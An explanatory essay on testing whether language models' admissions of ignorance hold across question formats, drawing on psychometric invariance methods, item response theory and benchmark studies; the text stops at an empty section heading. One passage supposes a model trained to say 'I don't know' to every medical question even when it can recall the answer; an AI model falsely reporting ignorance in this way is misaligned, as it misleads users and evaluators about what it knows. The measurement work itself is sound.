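# Testing whether a language model's reports of ignorance hold across question formats

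## Ignorance, refusal and question formats: what is being measured

A large language model is a computer program that generates text in reply to a prompt. Some replies amount to admissions of ignorance: "I don't know", a hedge, or the choice of an "unsure" option. Developers and independent testers count these admissions because a model that answers every question produces errors that readers can easily take for facts. The count can depend on how the tester asks. Researchers in psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and attitudes with tests, have long faced the same difficulty with people, and they have methods for deciding whether two ways of asking measure the same thing.

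*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the question of which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). A tester could ask one model this question in four ways and might get replies like the invented ones below.

| Format | Prompt | Possible reply | What a scorer would record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free text | Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club? | "I don't know." | Ignorance |
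| Multiple choice | The same question, with Oasis, three other bands and "I don't know" as options | Oasis | A correct answer |
| Yes/no question about knowledge | Do you know which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club? | "Yes." | A claim to know |
| Conversation | The free-text question, then "Are you sure?" | First "The Stone Roses", then "I may be wrong about that." | An error, then a sign of doubt |

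The free-text prompt and the opening of the conversation are identical, but the replies differ. This can happen because a model's word choice is normally partly random.

Here, a format is how a tester asks a question and how the model answers it, as in the first column. A self-report of ignorance is any reply in which a model says or signals that it does not know an answer. The free-text reply is a clear self-report, the end of the conversation is a weaker one, and the other two replies contain none. Depending on the format, a tester asking about this single fact could describe the model as ignorant, knowledgeable, sure of itself, or wrong and then unsure.

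### Four things inside one reply

An "I don't know" reply can reflect whether the model can produce the answer, how well it can estimate its chance of being right, how readily it declines, and whether it treats the request as off limits.

A model may fail to retrieve a fact it has stored. Calderon and colleagues tested the two separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions for each. A fact counts as stored if the model can supply it when given the passage that originally led up to it. It counts as known if the model can answer four questions about it, two in each direction (which band first played at the Boardwalk, and where Oasis first played). The strongest models, among them GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but, without extra reasoning before the answer, failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third. So a model may have stored the Boardwalk fact and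 be unable to retrieve it when asked directly, yet pick it out of a list.

Estimating the chance of being right is a separate ability. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that most gains in factual accuracy have come from adding facts to models rather than making them more aware of where their knowledge ends. They also distinguish calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers, from discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In their example, a model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to identify which answers are wrong.

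A second model also gets 60 of 100 questions right. It gives 90% confidence to fifty of its answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% to the other fifty, of which 15 are right, so it is also calibrated. If each model declines whenever its confidence falls below 50%, the first answers everything and makes 40 errors. The second answers fifty questions and makes only five errors, but also withholds 15 correct answers.

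How often the second model reports ignorance depends on its threshold, the confidence below which it declines to answer. With the same knowledge and confidence, it answers all hundred questions if the threshold is 20% and declines all hundred if it is 95%. A developer can change the threshold in training, and a user may be able to change it with an instruction, so a change in the number of "I don't know" replies doesn't necessarily mean that the model's knowledge has changed.

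The model may also decline to answer for reasons unrelated to its knowledge. If a user asks for a private citizen's home address, the model may reply "I can't help with that" whether or not it has the address. Here, abstention means declining because the answer is unknown or too uncertain, and refusal means declining because the model treats the request as one it should not fulfil.

Much of the literature uses "abstention" for both ignorance and refusal. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as refusal to answer a query and gives three grounds: nobody could answer the query as put, the model is not confident enough, or answering would conflict with human values. This definition is sensible for an engineer whose system should hold back in all three cases, but poor for measuring ignorance. The same ambiguity affects scoring. The instructions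 for an automated grader in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) list "I don't know", "I am not sure" and "I can't say" as examples of abstention, and also count replies that point out a fault in the question. The words "I can't say" could express either ignorance or refusal.

### Knowing and saying so

With refusals set aside, crossing what the model knows with what it replies gives four cases.

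| | The model gives an answer | The model reports that it does not know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The model knows the answer** | Usually a correct answer | A mistaken report of ignorance |
| **The model does not know the answer** | An error or a lucky guess | An accurate report of ignorance |

A transcript shows which column a reply belongs in, but the tester has to estimate the row, which is whether the model knows the answer, from other answers. That estimate depends on a rule the tester chose.

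*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) sorts questions into a grid much like this one. It samples ten answers to each trivia question and counts the model as knowing the answer only if all ten are correct. The paper acknowledges that this threshold is adjustable. A question with seven correct answers out of ten is "unknown" under its main rule but "known" if the threshold drops to 70%. Calderon and colleagues sample eight answers per question and require more than half to be correct on each of their four questions about the fact.

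*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) notes that the literature has no well-defined notion of knowledge for language models and proposes a third rule, which measures how consistently a model ranks correct answers above plausible wrong ones. The ranking can come from the probabilities the model assigns to its output or from its internal activations, which the researchers read with a small classifier trained on other questions. They tested three models with public parameters on about 1,700 questions. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

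The model does not know those facts under the ten-answers rule but knows them perfectly under the ranking rule. An "I don't know" reply to one of those questions would therefore be accurate or mistaken depending on the researcher's definition, even though the model is the same. Looking inside the model does not reveal the row either, because the classifier's output is itself an estimate and can be wrong.

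### Constructs, respondents and two kinds of thermometer

Psychometricians use the word construct for the attribute that a test is meant to measure, such as factual knowledge or willingness to admit ignorance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with a person's height, which anyone can measure directly. An item is one question in a test, and a respondent is whoever answers it.

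The respondents here are models. Most work of this kind treats each model as an individual, and *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) does so explicitly. This choice needs some care because a model's boundaries are less clear than a person's. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a public ranking of models on factual questions, has separate entries for Claude Fable 5.2 at its "max", "xhigh" and "high" settings. A researcher could count these as three respondents or as one respondent tested three times.

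*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) treats validity as a question of what scores mean, and the meaning of a human score does not automatically carry over to a model. A model may endorse the statement "I worry about the future", but anxiety in people presupposes a persistent self, among other features that nobody has established in current models. The paper proposes redefining such a construct as a "computational analog", which keeps its role in the theory but allows for a different mechanism. Ignorance is probably easier to redefine this way than anxiety, since a tester can define it by failures to answer. Willingness to admit ignorance is harder to redefine, because training could attach the phrase "I don't know" to certain kinds of question regardless of what the model can recall.

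If changing the format changes the scores, it matters how it changes them. A thermometer that always reads two degrees high can be corrected by subtracting two, and even uncorrected it ranks rooms correctly from cold to hot. A thermometer that also responds to humidity may rank a damp, cool cellar above a dry, warm attic, and no single correction will fix it, because it is partly measuring something other than temperature.

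Changing the question format can shift every model's score by the same amount, or it can make the score depend on a different ability. Suppose three models reply "I don't know" to 30%, 20% and 10% of free-text questions. If their multiple-choice rates are 25%, 15% and 5%, the new format has lowered every rate by five points, and the tester can allow for that. If the rates are instead 5%, 18% and 12%, the model that reported ignorance most often now does so least. Some other ability, perhaps skill at eliminating implausible options, may be affecting the score. Chance can also reorder three models, so the tester needs more evidence than the change in ranking. An even shift doesn't rule out a faulty format, because models with similar training may be about equally good at eliminating options, which could change all their rates by similar amounts.

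In psychometrics, a test without either fault has measurement invariance, and a fault in a particular item is called differential item functioning. A rougher check uses correlations. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* traces this check to work from the 1950s. Measures of one construct should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and more strongly than they do with measures of separate constructs (discriminant validity). Models that often report ignorance in free text should therefore also do so in multiple choice, and those two rates should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with the rate of refusal.

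### Reading one format as a property of the model

Published scores seldom come with a check of this kind. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents its benchmark as a measure of a model's ability to recall facts and to abstain when its knowledge is insufficient. The ranking based on it gives each model a single "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right. Artificial Analysis says that where the model answered wrongly, it should have "refused or admitted to not knowing". The rate therefore treats refusal and abstention as one category.

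When Artificial Analysis compared the benchmark's public and private questions across 86 models in October 2026, net scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991. The ranking therefore appears not to depend on the particular questions used. But both sets use the same format, so their agreement isn't evidence that the ranking would hold if the questions were multiple choice or came up in the middle of a conversation.

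Developers use the same material. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the report of test results published with those models in September 2026, takes its abstention figures from the public part of AA-Omniscience. It measures honesty with MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, and excessive refusal with an automated audit based on simulated scenarios. Because the tasks and formats both differ, a difference between a model's abstention score and its honesty score could come from the construct, the format or both. Anthropic qualifies its summary of abstention with the words "on closed-book factual questions". Anyone who drops that qualification and treats the score as a general measure of how readily the model abstains is assuming that it would hold in other formats. A hospital that used the score to choose a model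 to talk with patients would be relying on that assumption.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how far benchmark papers justify treating a score as a measure of an attribute. Its 29 expert reviewers coded 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences up to 2024, each of which introduced or substantially modified a benchmark for language models. Of these articles, 53.4% presented evidence for construct validity, meaning that the score reflects the attribute it is supposed to measure. This criterion was fairly lenient, since an article could meet it by suggesting that its design better captured what users intend. Only 35.2% compared their results with those of other benchmarks for similar attributes, which might reveal that a score is affected by some other attribute. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests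 to compare results.

Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the articles they reviewed defined what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned contested concepts. They single out alignment benchmarks, with targets such as "harmlessness", as often having this problem. The percentages are approximate, since two people who coded the same 46 articles reached moderate agreement (0.524, where 1 is complete agreement). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

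About 58% of the benchmarks used a single response format: 18.5% used only multiple choice, 17.8% only free responses, 13.2% only short free responses, and 8.6% only structured output, such as computer-readable records. The rest used more than one format, but a benchmark can do this by putting different items in each format, and then nobody can separate the effect of the format from the difficulty of the items. Bean and colleagues advise authors to assess how format constraints affect performance. Their coding scheme recorded which formats each benchmark used, but not whether the same item appeared in more than one.

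## How to test whether a measure means the same in two formats

Psychometricians compare respondents who have the same level of the trait the test measures and check whether they give each answer equally often in both formats. They do this because comparing average scores won't show whether the new format has shifted every score evenly or made the scores depend on a different ability.

### Meredith's definition and the factor model

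The standard definition comes from Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, apply it to language models and write it as

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X is the reply to an item, g is the respondent's group, and F is the probability distribution of replies. ξ is the latent variable, which nobody observes and researchers estimate from the pattern of answers. The equation means that once you know a respondent's level on the latent variable, knowing their group doesn't help you predict the reply. Meredith's groups were made up of people, but formats can take their place. If 40% of models with a certain tendency to report ignorance say "I don't know" to an item in free text, 40% of models with that tendency must also do so in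 multiple choice. Sühr and colleagues conclude that where this fails, either the test is flawed or the construct differs between the groups.

To test the definition, researchers need an equation that links the latent variable to the replies. For a yes/no outcome such as abstention, a factor model assumes an underlying score y*:

y* = λη + ε, with abstention whenever y* is greater than τ

In this equation, η is the latent variable (the ξ of the definition), here the tendency to report ignorance. The loading λ is how strongly the replies depend on η. The residual ε contains everything else that affects the reply, including the item's subject and the randomness in a language model's output. The threshold τ is a point on the scale of y*, not a confidence level.

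Suppose that η has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across language models, that y* also has a variance of 1, and that in free text λ is 0.8 and τ is 0.5. Then η accounts for 0.8² = 0.64 of the variance in y*, which leaves 0.36 for ε, or a standard deviation of 0.6. A language model with an average tendency (η = 0) abstains only if ε exceeds 0.5, which is 0.83 standard deviations above the mean of ε. With a normal distribution, this happens about 20% of the time. For a language model with η = 1, the mean of y* is 0.8, so the threshold is half a standard deviation below the mean and abstention rises to 69%.

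Two other formats, also invented, each change one of the numbers.

| Format | λ | τ | Abstention at η = 0 | Abstention at η = 1 | Average over all models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free text | 0.8 | 0.5 | 20% | 69% | 31% |
| Conversation | 0.8 | -0.5 | 80% | 98% | 69% |
| Multiple choice | 0.3 | 0.5 | 30% | 42% | 31% |

The conversation format more than doubles average abstention by moving the threshold. The replies still depend on the trait to the same degree, so a tester who knows the size of the shift can allow for it. In multiple choice the average is the same as in free text, but the replies depend only weakly on the trait. Going from η = 0 to η = 1 raises abstention by 12 points instead of 49. A tester who compared only averages would wrongly distrust the conversation format and accept the multiple-choice one.

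### What each level of invariance permits

Researchers usually break Meredith's requirement into levels, each stricter than the one before. The least strict, configural invariance, requires the same items to depend on the same latent variables in both formats. It would fail if ten items all reflected one tendency in free text, but five of them also reflected skill at eliminating options in multiple choice. Configural invariance alone doesn't justify comparing any numbers between formats.

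Metric invariance also requires the loadings to be equal across formats. A researcher can then compare how the latent variable relates to other variables, for example whether the tendency to report ignorance falls as steeply with model size in one format as in the other. In the example above, free text and conversation meet this condition, but multiple choice does not.

Scalar invariance also requires equal thresholds, or equal intercepts when the items are rating scales rather than yes/no questions. Researchers need this level to compare amounts, for example to test whether language models have a greater tendency to report ignorance in conversation than in free text. With yes/no items, researchers often test loadings and thresholds together, because a single threshold gives too little information to set the scale of y* separately in each format.

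Meredith also defined strict invariance, which requires equal residual variances, and argued that fairness depends on it. Wu, Li and Zumbo (2007) agree in *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance*, but note that researchers are less strict in practice. They cite a review of invariance tests in applied psychology in which 99% of studies checked the loadings but only 12% checked the intercepts, which must also be equal for averages to be comparable.

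Wu and colleagues also warn against equating a latent variable with a construct. An analyst creates a latent variable statistically from item responses, while a construct gets its meaning from a theory. Invariance tests show, at best, that two latent variables are equivalent. Two formats could therefore pass every level of invariance testing even if both measured a habit of cautious phrasing rather than awareness of ignorance.

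### How much worse the fit may become

The usual test starts with a configural model, which gives each format its own loadings and thresholds. The researcher then refits the model with the loadings forced to be equal across formats, and then with the thresholds forced to be equal too. These models are nested, meaning that each is the previous one with fewer free parameters, so the fit can only stay the same or get worse. The researcher has to decide how much worse the fit can get before rejecting the assumption that the loadings or thresholds are equal.

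The traditional method is a chi-squared difference test, but its result depends heavily on sample size. The statistic is the loss of fit multiplied by one less than the number of respondents. A loss of 0.02 gives a value of 4 with 201 respondents and 40 with 2,001. If the researcher has constrained five loadings, the critical value at the 5% level is about 11, so the same loss of fit passes in the small sample and fails in the large one.

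Many researchers therefore use the comparative fit index (CFI), which compares a model's misfit with that of a baseline model in which no items are related:

CFI = 1 − d(model) / d(baseline)

The quantity d is the chi-squared value minus the degrees of freedom, or zero if that is negative. A model that fits perfectly has a CFI of 1. Gordon Cheung and Roger Rensvold proposed in 2002 that invariance is acceptable at each step if the CFI falls by no more than 0.01.

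*A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (2026) applies the sequence to an English questionnaire and its Chinese translation. The CFI was 0.974 for the configural model, 0.971 with equal loadings and 0.964 with equal intercepts. Both drops are smaller than the 0.01 the rule allows, so the researchers treated the two versions as comparable.

They might have decided differently under another rule. Meade, Johnson and Braddy simulated data that were not invariant in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, and a limit of 0.002 seemed to perform well. The questionnaire exceeds that limit at both steps.

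The 0.01 rule is particularly doubtful for abstention because researchers developed it on items with many answer categories. Khademi, Wells and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Appropriacy of CFI and TLI Cutoff Value in Multiple-Group CFA Test*, tried it on simulated 40-item tests with yes/no scoring. They altered 10% or 20% of the items so that respondents of equal ability in two groups could differ by half a point in expected total score. With 500 respondents per group and a guessing rate in the model, the CFI fell by at most 0.003, so all these faulty tests would have passed under the rule.

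A better approach is to choose a cutoff by simulating the study at hand. Groskurth, Bhaktha and Lechner (2025), in *The simulation-cum-ROC approach*, caution that fixed cutoffs are valid only in settings similar to the simulations that produced them, and use simulation to generate tailored ones. *Dynamic Measurement Invariance Cutoffs for Two-Group Fit Index Differences* does the same for changes in fit between nested models. A researcher comparing formats could simulate data with the study's actual numbers of language models and items, once with invariance holding and once with a violation large enough to matter, and choose the cutoff that best separates the two cases. With few language models, there may be no cutoff that separates them well.

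### Item response theory and the guessing floor

Item response theory (IRT) describes each item with a curve that gives the probability of a certain answer at each level of the trait being measured. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993) used both approaches in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory* to test whether mood ratings from Minnesota and China were comparable. The two approaches are closely related for yes/no items. An item's discrimination (the steepness of its curve) is λ/√(1 − λ²), and its difficulty (the position of the curve) is τ/λ. In the earlier example, the discrimination is 1.33 in free text and 0.31 in multiple choice.

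IRT is especially useful for correctness, because it can include guessing. Khademi and colleagues give the three-parameter version as

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−1.7a(θ − b)))

where θ is the respondent's ability, a is discrimination, b is difficulty and c is the guessing rate. A free-text question about an obscure name has a c near zero. With four options, someone who knows nothing still has a 25% chance of being right.

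Take an item with a = 1 and b = 0. A language model whose ability is two units below the item's difficulty answers correctly 3% of the time in free text and 27% of the time in multiple choice. The rates are 50% and 62.5% when ability equals difficulty, and 97% and 98% when ability is two units above it. The knowledge is identical in both formats, but multiple choice adds 24 percentage points to the weak model's score and about one to the strong model's. An analyst who leaves out the guessing parameter c will find the multiple-choice items easier and less discriminating, and could mistake this for evidence that they measure a different kind of knowledge.

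Setting the guessing parameter c to 0.25 doesn't fully account for guessing on four-option questions. A model that can rule out two options guesses correctly half the time, and a model that picks "I don't know" whenever it would otherwise guess is almost never right by guessing. The rate of correct guesses therefore depends partly on the model's willingness to abstain, so an analyst has to model abstention and correctness together if the options include "I don't know".

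Free-text answers can be misgraded because the grader has to recognise a correct answer however the model words it. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 8.8% of the items in GSM8K, a widely used set of arithmetic word problems, contain errors. In one case the grader accepted "$7" but marked "$7.00" wrong. After researchers removed the faulty items, DeepSeek-R1 rose from ninth to second among eleven models. A tester should therefore check the grading before attributing a gap between formats to the models.

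### Differential item functioning

A test can look sound overall even if one item shows differential item functioning (DIF), meaning that respondents who match on the construct answer the item differently depending on their group. The Mantel-Haenszel test, one of the oldest methods for detecting DIF, needs only counts.

Suppose a tester asks 60 language models the same question twice, once in free text and once as multiple choice. The tester sorts the models into three groups of 20 by how often they abstain on a separate set of questions, then counts their replies to the original question.

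| Band | Free text: abstain / answer | Multiple choice: abstain / answer | Odds ratio within the band |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstains often | 14 / 6 | 8 / 12 | 3.5 |
| Abstains sometimes | 10 / 10 | 4 / 16 | 4.0 |
| Abstains rarely | 4 / 16 | 1 / 19 | 4.75 |

To combine the bands, the tester multiplies free-text abstentions by multiple-choice answers in each band, divides by the band's 40 replies, and adds the results, which gives (14 × 12 + 10 × 16 + 4 × 19) / 40 = 10.1. Doing the same with free-text answers and multiple-choice abstentions gives (6 × 8 + 10 × 4 + 16 × 1) / 40 = 2.6. The common odds ratio is 10.1 / 2.6, or about 3.9, so the odds of abstaining are nearly four times as high in free text as in multiple choice for models in the same band.

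The Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, converts this ratio to the delta scale by multiplying its natural logarithm by −2.35, which gives about −3.2 here. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) lists the usual cutoffs for the absolute value: below 1 is negligible, 1 to 1.5 is moderate, and 1.5 or more is large. At 1.5, if 50% of one group give a particular answer, about 35% of matched respondents in the other group give it. In the example, the middle band falls from 50% to 20%.

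The Mantel-Haenszel test works best when the effect runs in the same direction in every band, which is called uniform DIF. It can miss a change in loading. In the factor example, abstention at η = −1, 0 and 1 is 2%, 20% and 69% in free text, and 20%, 30% and 42% in multiple choice. With equal numbers of models at those three levels, the common odds ratio is 0.98, close to the value of 1 that indicates no DIF. Free text produces fewer abstentions than multiple choice at the two lower levels and more at the top one, and these differences nearly cancel.

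Logistic regression can detect both uniform and non-uniform differential item functioning (DIF). Cichrová and colleagues give a version that predicts the log odds of an answer from the matching score, the group (here, the question format), and the product of score and group. The group term detects uniform DIF, which is roughly a shifted threshold. The product term detects non-uniform DIF, in which the gap between formats changes with the respondent's level, as it does when the loading changes.

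All of these methods depend on the matching score. Suppose multiple choice lowers abstention on every item as much as on this one, so that a model that abstains on half the free-text items abstains on only a fifth of the multiple-choice ones. If the tester matches on a separate set of free-text questions, every item shows an odds ratio near 3.9 and counts as having large DIF. If the tester matches each reply on the abstention rate within its own format, a model that abstains on half the free-text items is compared with a model that abstains on half the multiple-choice items. On a typical item both abstain about half the time, so the odds ratio is close to 1 and the tester misses the format-wide shift.

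Factor models have the same ambiguity. Lowering the threshold τ by 1 on items with a loading of 0.8 has the same effect on replies as raising η, the language models' tendency to report ignorance, by 1.25, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. If every item shifts this way, the data cannot show whether the format changed τ or η.

To test whether a measure means the same in two formats, researchers use anchor items, which they assume behave the same in both. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) uses four anchors to test whether yes/no questions about child-rearing, a common measure of authoritarianism, work alike for Black and white Americans. In a study of formats, a tester could use 20 questions as anchors, keeping them in free text in both versions of the test, and vary the format of the rest. A general drop in abstention on the varied questions would then show up as differential item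 functioning (DIF). If the anchors came from the varied questions instead, only items that departed from the general drop would show DIF. The two designs test different things, so a report of "no DIF" means little unless it names the anchors. Researchers have already run item-level audits on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and on translated tests.

### When the same models answer in every format

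Most of the methods above were designed to compare separate groups, such as English and Chinese speakers, but in a study of formats, the same language models usually supply both sets of replies. A model that answers a question about where Oasis first played in one format is likely to answer it in the other, so its two replies are not independent. The Mantel-Haenszel test on the counts above gives a chi-squared value of 8.2 and a p-value of about 0.004, but it treats the 120 replies as if they came from 120 different models.

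The simplest remedy is a paired test, which uses only the models that abstain in one format but not the other. In the example, 28 models abstain in free text and 13 in multiple choice. Suppose 17 abstain only in free text and two only in multiple choice. If the format made no difference, these 19 models would split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 0.0007. If the counts were 22 and seven instead, the totals would still be 28 and 13, but the probability would be about 0.008. A paired test shows that the format changes the rate of abstention, but not whether the loading has changed.

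A repeated-measures factor model can give each format its own latent variable, then test whether loadings and thresholds are equal across the two. Lecture notes on *Longitudinal Measurement/Factorial Invariance* set out the same sequence of levels of invariance for people measured more than once. The residuals for the two versions of an item must be free to correlate, because both versions concern the same fact. Otherwise, correlation due to the shared fact may count as part of the general tendency, making the two latent variables look more alike than they are.

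This design also gives an estimate of the correlation between the two latent variables, which separate groups can't provide. That correlation could be only 0.4 even if the loadings and thresholds matched perfectly. The items would then relate to their latent variable in the same way in both formats, but the language models most likely to report ignorance in free text would often not be the ones most likely to do so in conversation.

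Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a broader design in 1959, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. A researcher measures each of several traits by several methods and compares the correlations. The invented figures below are for two traits, reporting ignorance and refusing requests.

| Pair of measures | If scores mainly follow the trait | If scores mainly follow the format |
| --- | --- | --- |
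| Ignorance in free text and ignorance in multiple choice | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Ignorance and refusal, both in free text | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Ignorance in free text and refusal in multiple choice | 0.15 | 0.10 |

In the right-hand column, how a model handles free text in general predicts its score better than how readily it reports ignorance. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) adapts the scheme to language models and writes an observed shift in output as the sum of a trait effect, a method effect and random error. Its measures include sensitivity to paraphrase and the range of views a model expresses, so the framework would need new measures to test reports of ignorance.

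Mixing formats without such a design can create a false trait. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) keeps its scenario questions out of its main factor analysis because they use a different answer scale from its direct questions. Pooling the two could produce a "format factor" that reflects only how the questions were asked.

All of these factor designs study differences between language models. A tester can also compare one model's replies across many questions, but this measures something different. Suppose every model in a sample abstains on the same share of questions in free text as in multiple choice, so the two formats agree perfectly across models. One of those models could still abstain on 30 of 100 questions in each format with only nine questions in common, the overlap expected by chance (30% of 30). Its abstention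 rate would be stable even though its reports of ignorance about particular facts were not. Someone choosing between models may care mainly about the rate, while a user deciding whether to trust a particular answer needs the formats to agree on individual questions.

### Objections to factor models of language models

A study may include too few language models to fit a repeated-measures model. With ten yes/no items in two formats, the repeated-measures model has about 50 quantities to estimate: 20 loadings, 20 thresholds, ten correlations between residuals, and the correlation between the latent variables. A sample of 25 language models is too small to estimate them all. But larger samples exist. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave a personality questionnaire to 244 language models, and Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists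 more than 4,500.

Those counts overstate the evidence because many of the models are related. The 244 models come from 49 families, about five per family, and models in the same family may share training data and methods. If models within a family have a correlation of 0.6, the standard correction for clustered samples divides 244 by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.6 = 3.4. The sample then gives about as much information about an average as 72 unrelated models would. A researcher can resample whole families instead of single models when estimating uncertainty, but this does not make the sample more varied.

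Abstention rates in two formats can also correlate only because of model size. Larger models tend to know more, so they could abstain less in every format. If size has a correlation of −0.7 with abstention in both free text and multiple choice, it alone produces a correlation of 0.49 between them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* found this problem in ordinary factor models of benchmark scores, where the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for size.

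Its alternative, the structured capabilities model, uses a language model's size to help predict a set of latent capabilities, then uses those capabilities to predict benchmark scores, allowing for measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, it fitted the data better than ordinary factor models on indices that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on unseen benchmarks more accurately than methods based on scaling laws, which link performance to size. This approach is better than subtracting the effect of size, which would also remove real differences in knowledge. It would still be hard to apply to reports of ignorance from commercial models whose developers don't publish the models' size.

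*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, from October 2025, leaves out factor analysis because the method relies on a properly constructed sample of individuals, and it is unclear how to construct one from language models. There is no obvious population of models to draw from, and a researcher would have to decide whether to weight them by number of users, by developer, or not at all. Giving one model many personas produces more "respondents", but the results could then depend on which personas the researcher chose.

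This objection is strongest against claims about language models in general. A researcher who only wants to know whether two formats agree for the 86 models on a particular leaderboard can describe those models without treating them as a sample. The loadings would then describe only that set and could change when new models were added. Paired comparisons within a single model avoid the problem, but they can't show how models differ from each other.

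Refusal raises a separate problem. Truong and colleagues exclude safety tests from their framework because the correct response depends on context and values, so a single scale from low to high ability may not suit these tests. Researchers fitting a factor model to refusals would have to define what the scale means before a test of invariance could be informative.

### What a failed test would show

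Different faults produce different patterns of results, but most patterns have more than one possible explanation. Even passing every test doesn't show that a model's reports of ignorance are true. If a model has learned in training to answer "I don't know" to every medical question, it may do so in every format, even for facts it can recall, so its reports would be consistent but often false.

| Pattern | What it would show | What it would not show |
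| --- | --- | --- |
| Items group differently in the two formats | The formats do not share one structure, so their scores are not comparable | That the models have no stable tendency to report ignorance |
| Loadings are lower in one format | Replies in that format track the trait less closely | What they track instead |
| Loadings match but thresholds shift on all items | Raw rates are not comparable between formats without a correction | Which format gives the right rate, or whether the trait itself moved |
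| A few items show DIF against the anchors | Those items depend on something besides the trait in one format | That the whole format is faulty, or that the anchors are sound |
| Loadings and thresholds match, but the two latent variables correlate weakly | The formats order the models differently | Which order predicts behaviour in use |
| Different traits in one format correlate more strongly than one trait across formats | The format has a large influence on scores | That the traits do not exist |
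| Multiple-choice accuracy is higher, and the gap closes once the analysis includes guessing | Guessing is enough to explain the gap | That the models can recall every answer they can recognise |
| All tests pass and replies agree across formats | The formats give comparable scores for these models and items | That the replies are true, since consistent answers can be consistently false |

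## What tests of people found about question format and "don't know"

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether multiple-choice and open questions measure the same knowledge. *Stop Worrying about Multiple-Choice* (Goecke, Staab and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which multiple-choice scores explained only half the variance in essay scores, and other work in which the two formats correlated at about 0.90. The formats could plausibly differ because picking an answer from a list may require only recognition, while an open question requires recall. If these are separate abilities, changing the format could change how people rank.

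### The same facts in three formats

Goecke and colleagues tested this in two online studies, using 72 questions from the natural sciences, life sciences, social sciences and humanities. Each question had three formats. For example, "What is the capital of Sweden?" could be a multiple-choice question with four options, an open question, or an open question with a cue such as the first letter of the answer.

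In the first study, 142 people answered all 72 questions once each. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups that saw each question in a different format, so about a third of the sample answered each question in each format. The percentages below are estimates from the study's regression model for a typical person and a typical question.

| Format | Odds of a correct answer, relative to multiple choice | Chance of a correct answer |
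| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple choice | 1 | 56% |
| Open with a cue | 0.38 | 32% |
| Open | 0.21 | 21% |

Scores were 1.31 to 1.49 standard deviations higher on multiple choice than on open questions, a very large gap. Blind guessing explains only part of it. Someone who can produce 21% of the answers and guesses at random among four options on the rest would get about 41% right in multiple choice, well short of the observed 56%. People may have recognised some answers they couldn't recall, or ruled out options that looked implausible. Goecke and colleagues point out that the wrong options are rarely equally attractive, so the true guessing rate is hard to estimate.

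The second study tested whether the formats rank people in the same order. Its 300 participants each answered 24 questions per format, with no question in more than one format. The researchers fitted a factor model with a separate latent variable for each format, and report that the correlations between these variables reached 1. The estimate for the two open formats was slightly above 1, which can happen because the model corrects for measurement error. A model with a single latent variable for all three formats fitted about as well (p = 0.49 for the difference). The subject of the questions mattered much more than the format, as replacing the three format variables with four for the fields of knowledge raised the comparative fit index from 0.917 to 0.992.

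Goecke and colleagues also added two factors to capture anything the open formats might measure besides knowledge. These factors were weak, and the improvement in fit just missed significance (p = 0.055), so a small effect of format remains possible.

This is the most complete test of format discussed here, but it doesn't cover every level of invariance. Because each format had its own questions, the researchers could not check whether a question had the same loading in two formats. They also combined the questions into four bundles per format before fitting the models, which can hide a problem with a single question. The first study used the same questions in every format, but the researchers excluded three of them from the analysis because their odds ratios were extreme. Those three might have shown differential item functioning, but most formats had fewer than 50 replies per question,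 so the extreme ratios could also be due to chance.

Multiple-choice tests of factual knowledge appear to rank people well but overstate how many facts they can recall. The study has little bearing on whether people admit ignorance equally readily in each format, because it gave them no comparable way to do so. Participants were told to guess on multiple-choice questions they couldn't answer, and to write "I do not know" or a question mark on open ones. Graders marked those replies as wrong.

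### Ignorance or reluctance to guess

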